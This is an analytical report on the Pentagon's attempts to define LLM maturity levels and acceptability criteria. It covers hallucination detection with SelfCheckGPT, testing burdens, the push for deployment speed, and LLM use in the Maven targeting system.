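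Michael later acknowledged that the rules on AI had been unclear to staff, "so we just blew through that". TechRadar credits the platform's success partly to clear guidance, which is hard to reconcile with the complaints at launch. Some training has followed. In July 2026, a CDAO team taught sailors in Hawaii to build AI agents, which are programs that use an LLM to carry out multi-step tasks. But the pressure to use the tools remains strong. One official quoted in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) won't see staff who bring work they haven't run through AI at least once.

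Commercial LLMs also run on classified systems, and the Pentagon plans to put the strongest ones on its secret and top secret networks and into its most restricted programs. Commercial models are already part of the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that combines intelligence and speeds up targeting. Michael told reporters that Maven's users had moved from Anthropic's Claude to ChatGPT and Grok after the Pentagon's contract dispute with Anthropic. Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). Cameron Stanley, who heads the CDAO, said Maven had helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during the Iran conflict.

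That is about one target every four minutes, day and night. Many teams would have worked in parallel, so the rate doesn't measure how long anyone spent checking each target. These accounts also don't explain what the LLMs contributed. Summarizing reports for an analyst inside Maven is close to what Streilein recommended in 2024, whereas proposing targets is close to the use that, according to the February slide, requires the most confidence. The Pentagon intends to go further toward AI targeting. The CDAO's list of 2026 projects includes a network of agents for Indo-Pacific Command, with "initial targeting agents" due within the first year.

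Outsiders now know less about who is responsible. By late November 2026 the Pentagon had renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office and removed most of its leaders' names from its website. Vincent (2026) reported in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who was running the Maven program.

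## Defining acceptable performance before a model is used

Streilein's office hoped to settle which tasks an LLM could be trusted with before units depended on one. It planned to use the maturity model, a scale for rating how far people can rely on an LLM to be accurate and complete without human help. It also wanted acceptability criteria, which would define the performance an LLM must show for a given task and the checks required around it. The idea predates Task Force Lima by at least a few days. In an interview on 7 August 2023, quoted in CDAO's *Task Force Lima 101* (2023), Martell said his office had to lay out use cases and "acceptability conditions".

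### The call for ideas

That autumn the CDAO asked companies how to build such a scale. The text of the call, in OrangeSlices AI's *DOD CDAO Open Call for Large Language Model Maturity Model Ideas*, lists summarization, analysis and conversation as types of use, and accuracy, completeness and traceability (whether a reader can trace a statement to its source) as qualities to rate. Proposals had to specify acceptability criteria for each use case at each level of capability.

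Streilein promoted the call at a procurement forum on 30 November, a week before the deadline. In his slides, he gave the model three aims: to determine the level of capability each use case requires, to help organizations rate LLMs against those requirements, and to show where LLMs still had to improve. The last aim was partly meant to tell vendors what the Pentagon wanted to buy.

More than 35 proposals came in, and nine companies got a place at the working session, which DVIDS's *CDAO's Advantage DoD 2024* (2024) dates to 21 February. John Snow Labs, Parsons and iWorks presented maturity models. Microsoft, Scale AI and Amazon Web Services covered fitting LLMs into workflows, and BlueHalo, Expression and Tenet3 covered ways to validate the scale. Each company had 20 minutes, plus five for questions. Some of them sold AI products or services that the scale might later rate, so they had an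 interest in how it turned out.

A month later, in the talk that Breaking Defense covered, Streilein promised version 1.0 for the end of June 2024 and said he expected to keep revising it. It was to have three parts:

- a rubric of five levels for "how much the LLM autonomously takes care of accuracy and completeness";
- datasets for comparing LLMs with each other;
- a process for bringing an LLM of a given level into a workflow.

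The parts depend on one another. Without datasets, a vendor could claim any level it liked. A unit also needs the process to know which checks are required for a level-two LLM but not for a level-four LLM.

### Levels borrowed from self-driving cars

The rubric was modeled on the scale engineers use for driving automation, which runs from 0 to 5. At level 0 a person does all the driving. At level 1 the car helps with either steering or speed, and at level 2 it handles both while the driver watches the road. At level 3 the car drives itself in certain conditions, and the driver may look away but must take over when the car signals. At level 4 no one has to take over within the car's set conditions, and at level 5 it can drive anywhere.

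Streilein argued that automation leaves people with part of the job. If a car keeps its lane and avoids obstacles, he said, "you're still responsible for the other aspects of driving", such as leaving the highway. Users of an LLM should likewise know which part of the work the software handles and remain responsible for the rest.

Martell told Congress the next day that people had claimed level five for LLMs but that "objectively speaking, we're really at level three", with a few developers doing some work at level four. He was judging the models of March 2024 and did not define the levels for text. If the driving definitions carry over, his rating conflicts with Streilein's rule that a person must always verify the answer, because constant checking belongs to level two. A level three driver can look away because the car will alert them when they need to take over, but LLMs of that period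 often gave wrong answers with no warning.

A single level is also too coarse, because the same LLM may summarize well but calculate badly. Captain Lugo, who ran Task Force Lima, had offered a better version of the comparison in DefenseScoop's *Inside Task Force Lima's exploration of 180-plus generative AI use cases*. He said a self-driving car can be more mature on some roads than on others, and "the road conditions will be our acceptability criteria". On this version, a rating such as "level three" has meaning only for a specified task. A task that requires a certain standard of summarization would need an LLM that meets that standard, whatever its other strengths.

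Even so, drivers can usually see when the road changes. Someone who asks an LLM to summarize a report and then asks about an event the report doesn't mention has moved from a fairly safe task to a riskier one, but nothing in the window shows the change.

### Matching a model to a task

The February deck that Streilein opened includes a three-step method. For each use case, the steps are to list the capabilities the work requires, rate how much success depends on each, and then assess the LLM against those needs.

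A scenario in the CDAO's November 2023 slides can serve as an example. A fictional plans officer, Lieutenant Colonel Bob Stackhouse, has to update an operation plan whose annexes take a long time to review by hand. An LLM summarizes the documents for first drafts and cites its sources, and a logistics officer prompts it repeatedly to refine an estimate of fuel consumption. The ratings below, on a scale of 1 to 5, are invented for illustration.

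| Capability | Dependence | Level needed | LLM's level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarizing the plan and annexes | Medium | 3 | 4 |
| Finding and citing source passages | High | 4 | 4 |
| Estimating fuel consumption | Very high | 5 | 2 |
| Drafting in the required format | Low | 2 | 4 |

The needed levels and the LLM's levels both average 3.5, so an overall rating would show a perfect match even though the LLM falls three levels short on fuel, where a mistake could strand a unit. Rating each capability separately makes the remedy fairly obvious, which is to have ordinary planning software do the arithmetic and the LLM handle the text.

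The slide gives no rule for turning dependence into a required level, so two officers could fill in the third column differently and reach opposite conclusions. Good ratings on every line also don't guarantee a good overall result. If each of four capabilities works 95% of the time and failures are independent, all four work at the same time only about 81% of the time.

*LLM Maturity Model for AI Risk Management in the DoD* (2024), a proposal by Gray of the defense contractor Parsons, bases its levels on human performance rather than automation. It rates each characteristic of an LLM as Basic, Developing or Mature. Basic is the minimum acceptable level and may be well below the benchmark. Developing means slightly below or near average human performance, and still requires supervision. Mature means close to or better than the best people, and Gray considers it "suitable for unsupervised operations".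 John Snow Labs, according to the agenda, instead converted scores from benchmarking tools into levels.

Gray's top level is hard to reconcile with Streilein's demand for verification. Performing as well as the best people is not much of a reason to drop supervision, since militaries have second officers check the work of very good planners. In her example of choosing among three LLMs for a handheld tool that detects ciphers, operators judge the output for "coherence and reasonability", qualities that a hallucination usually has. Streilein nonetheless praised the proposal's approach and asked the company to present it, according to Parsons' *Recap And Reflections From The Advantage DoD Defense Data & AI Symposium* (2024), which is the company's own promotional account.

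### A score that did not track accuracy

All of these schemes require measuring accuracy, and having experts read every answer is slow. The CDAO's session included an early experiment with automatic substitutes for expert review, such as SelfCheckGPT, which flags likely hallucinations without consulting any outside source.

Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, started from the idea that a model that has learned a fact will repeat it, while a model that is making something up will say different things each time. Their method takes an answer, asks the model the same question $N$ more times with some randomness switched on (they used $N=20$), and compares each sentence of the original with the new answers. In the version based on BERTScore, a measure of how similar two sentences are in meaning, sentence $r_i$ gets the score

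$$S(i)=1-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\max_k B(r_i,s^n_k),$$

where $s^n_k$ is the $k$-th sentence of the $n$-th new answer and $B$ is the similarity. A sentence with a close match in every new answer scores near 0, and one with no match scores near 1. Another version, called NLI for natural language inference, uses a second model to estimate the probability that each new answer contradicts the sentence, and averages the results.

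In its developers' own test, SelfCheckGPT checked 238 Wikipedia-style passages written by GPT-3. Human readers judged 73% of the 1,908 sentences to be at least partly wrong, and SelfCheckGPT detected the errors considerably better than methods that used GPT-3's token probabilities.

In the Pentagon's experiment, subject experts rated the accuracy of an LLM's responses, and the presenters compared those ratings with the SelfCheckGPT scores. They found a "minimal relationship" with the BERTScore version and none with the NLI version. The slides suggest treating a score above 0.5 as a warning of hallucination. But if scores are unrelated to accuracy, then for any threshold $\tau$

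$$P(\text{accurate}\mid S<\tau)=P(\text{accurate}).$$

If a score is unrelated to accuracy and 80% of all answers are accurate, then 80% of the answers that pass a threshold on that score will be accurate too. A stricter threshold would reject more answers without making the rest more accurate, so a maturity level defined by the score would not indicate how accurate a model is.

The slides describe these results as initial and note that other work had found the metric promising, so the results don't show that it never works. Later research suggests why it failed here. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) found that detection methods of this kind detect consistency, not correctness. They gave two versions of Meta's Llama 3 a medical question about a pregnant patient and shuffled the multiple-choice options. One version kept changing its answer. The other always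 chose tetracycline, a drug with known risks in pregnancy, and would have passed a consistency check. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey, and *A statistical measure of trust in generative AI* (2026) also describe this weakness.

Repeating a question word for word may also miss errors that depend on its wording. Ganesh and colleagues found that changing the prompt's structure on one medical benchmark barely affected overall accuracy but changed the model's answer to more than half of the questions. The BERTScore version also handles details poorly, since "the unit moved in May" and "the unit moved in June" are very similar sentences. This weakness cannot explain the NLI result, because a contradiction test should catch the difference.

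In their deck, the presenters call comparison with experts the "gold standard" but admit that it takes a lot of time. To be 95% confident that an LLM's error rate is below 1%, testers need about 300 answers in a row without an error, because $0.99^{300}\approx0.05$. If each answer takes half an hour to check, as Johnson allowed for a ten-page summary, testing one LLM on one task takes 150 hours. Showing that the error rate is below 0.1% takes ten times as long, and a new version of the LLM may need a new test. In February 2024, four months before version 1.0 was due, the presenters were still asking whether these metrics had a usable threshold and how they would fit into a maturity model.

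### Minimum standard or guide

The CDAO's call asked for acceptability criteria, which Lugo described as a value that an LLM has to match. DefenseScoop reported in November 2023 that Deputy Secretary Hicks had said most commercial systems built on LLMs were not yet "technically mature enough" to comply with the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, and that responsible operational use required compliance. But according to GovCon Wire, Streilein said in March 2024 that the maturity model would show people what they had to add to their workflow, such as a person to verify the output, before they could accept the LLM's work. He said it was not "a bar that says if you're not above this capability, you can't use it".

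The positions fit together if the standard applies to the LLM and its checks combined. Two slides in the February deck bear the title "Workflow Acceptability Criteria", which supports that reading. Suppose again that a share $e$ of answers contain a serious error and the checker misses a share $m$ of those. A commander who will tolerate a share $L$ of answers with uncaught errors needs

$$e\,m\leq L.$$

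With $L$ at 1%, an LLM that errs 2% of the time is acceptable if its checker misses no more than half of its errors. One that errs 20% of the time needs a checker who misses no more than one in 20. Neither LLM is banned outright, as Streilein said, but the second is unusable wherever nobody can check that well. In practice, then, there is a maximum acceptable error rate, and it depends on how well the available people can check.

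This leaves open who chooses $L$. If each unit does, a unit in a hurry can pick a generous figure or overrate its checkers. The military services could impose stricter rules than the Pentagon's. The Space Force temporarily stopped its staff from using web-based generative AI in the autumn of 2023, but over data security rather than accuracy.

### What became of the maturity model

Inside Defense reported that Lugo at one point expected to release an initial version for comment "within the next month". Searches found no published version 1.0. Martell and Streilein, the project's two most prominent advocates, left within months of each other in 2024.

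Task Force Lima closed that December. CDAO's *Task Force Lima Executive Summary* does not mention the maturity model but reflects much of the thinking behind it. It lists hallucinations, poor explainability, security flaws and "limited test and evaluation techniques" as constraints on deployment. According to the summary, leaders should use generative AI only where it is well suited, and users should understand its limits before applying it to anything critical to safety or security. The task force also found that a shortage of computing power was already slowing even the most advanced pilot projects. It recommended more pilots, with embedded test teams and plain-language guidance for users.

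Its successor, the AI Rapid Capabilities Cell, had a budget of $100 million and began with four pilots run in 90-day increments. Federal News Network's *DoD sunsets Task Force Lima, introduces AI rapid capabilities cell* reports that the cell was to test a promising technology, decide whether it was useful and could grow, and then buy it more widely. Radha Plumb, Martell's successor, said that the Pentagon needed "its own reliability standards" and that the necessary level would vary "use case by use case". She called this a "'better brakes make faster trains' approach" in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon sunsets generative AI task force, launches rapid capabilities cell*. Streilein would probably have agreed, but a pilot tests one tool in one setting, so its result is hard to compare with another unit's unless both use the same tests, which the datasets in the maturity model were meant to supply.

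The CDAO published a generative AI toolkit in December 2024. According to CDAO's *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024), it guides project leaders through each stage of a product's life with assessments and 33 tools added for generative AI. It also includes a prescreening guide to help them decide whether generative AI is the right technology. The toolkit comes closest to the process Streilein had promised as the last part of version 1.0, but it helps leaders manage a project and does not provide a common scale for comparing competing LLMs.

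### Testing under pressure for speed

The new leadership has put speed first. In January 2026, Hegseth gave the CDAO 30 days to define "AI deployment velocity metrics" for its leading projects. Lopez reported in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* that he also said barriers to data sharing, security approval, "test and evaluation and contracting are now treated as operational risks". This is ambiguous, because a barrier to testing could be a shortage of testers or the tests themselves. But he set up a team that can waive any requirement not written into law, which suggests there will be fewer tests. In the same speech, he redefined responsible AI as "objectively truthful" AI used securely and lawfully, but checking whether an LLM meets that definition requires testing it.

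Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, had criticized the trend the year before, when the CDAO signed contracts with four developers of leading models. In remarks republished by the institute, she said that proper evaluation takes much longer than the contracts' timescales suggested, and that the Pentagon had recently halved its office of operational testing. She thought the commercial models would probably fail the usual standards for critical military systems. Models have improved a good deal since then, so that judgment may be out of date. Her case for independent assessment still holds however good the models are, because a buyer who relies on the vendor's figures cannot tell whether the vendor chose a flattering test.

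Advocates of speed reasonably reply that a slow test may not finish until after the vendor has replaced the LLM being tested. This is a reason to have tests that are ready in advance and easy to repeat. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* proposes writing such benchmarks into the Pentagon's testing rules, with performance measured against mission needs.

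Choosing the benchmarks is harder. A framework from the Acquisition Innovation Research Center, which studies defense procurement, pairs each capability with a type of task and a standard test. It pairs reasoning, for example, with multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge exam. A good MMLU score is weak evidence that an LLM can reconcile two annexes of a war plan.

*The Trust Calibration Maturity Model for Characterizing and Communicating Trustworthiness* (Steinmetz, Naugle et al., 2025), by researchers at Virginia Tech and the US nuclear weapons laboratories Sandia and Los Alamos, describes a way to rate an AI system for one named task at a time. The system receives a level from 1 to 4 on each of five dimensions: how well its performance is known, how well its bias and robustness are measured, transparency, safety and security, and usability. To earn a level, it must meet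 every requirement in that level. There is no overall score, so a high level on one dimension can't obscure a low level on another.

Steinmetz and colleagues' performance rating reflects how well a system's performance is known, not how good it is. A system that finds 80% of what it should, with a known margin of error, can outrank a more impressive one that nobody has tested on the same job. This suits Streilein's purpose because people can plan checks around a known error rate. The top level also requires testers to measure how well the person and the AI do the job together, which testing the LLM alone cannot show. However, the scheme sets no pass mark, and they concede that some of its criteria are subjective.

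In one example, they rated ChatGPT, running GPT-4, as a source of answers on nuclear science for an analyst who monitors compliance with nonproliferation agreements. It reached level 3 for usability but only level 2 for performance, despite strong results on a general science benchmark, because no one had systematically tested it on nuclear questions. The only public test set they knew of for the subject has 100 questions. A perfect score would show, with 95% confidence, only that an LLM's error rate on such questions is below about 3%.
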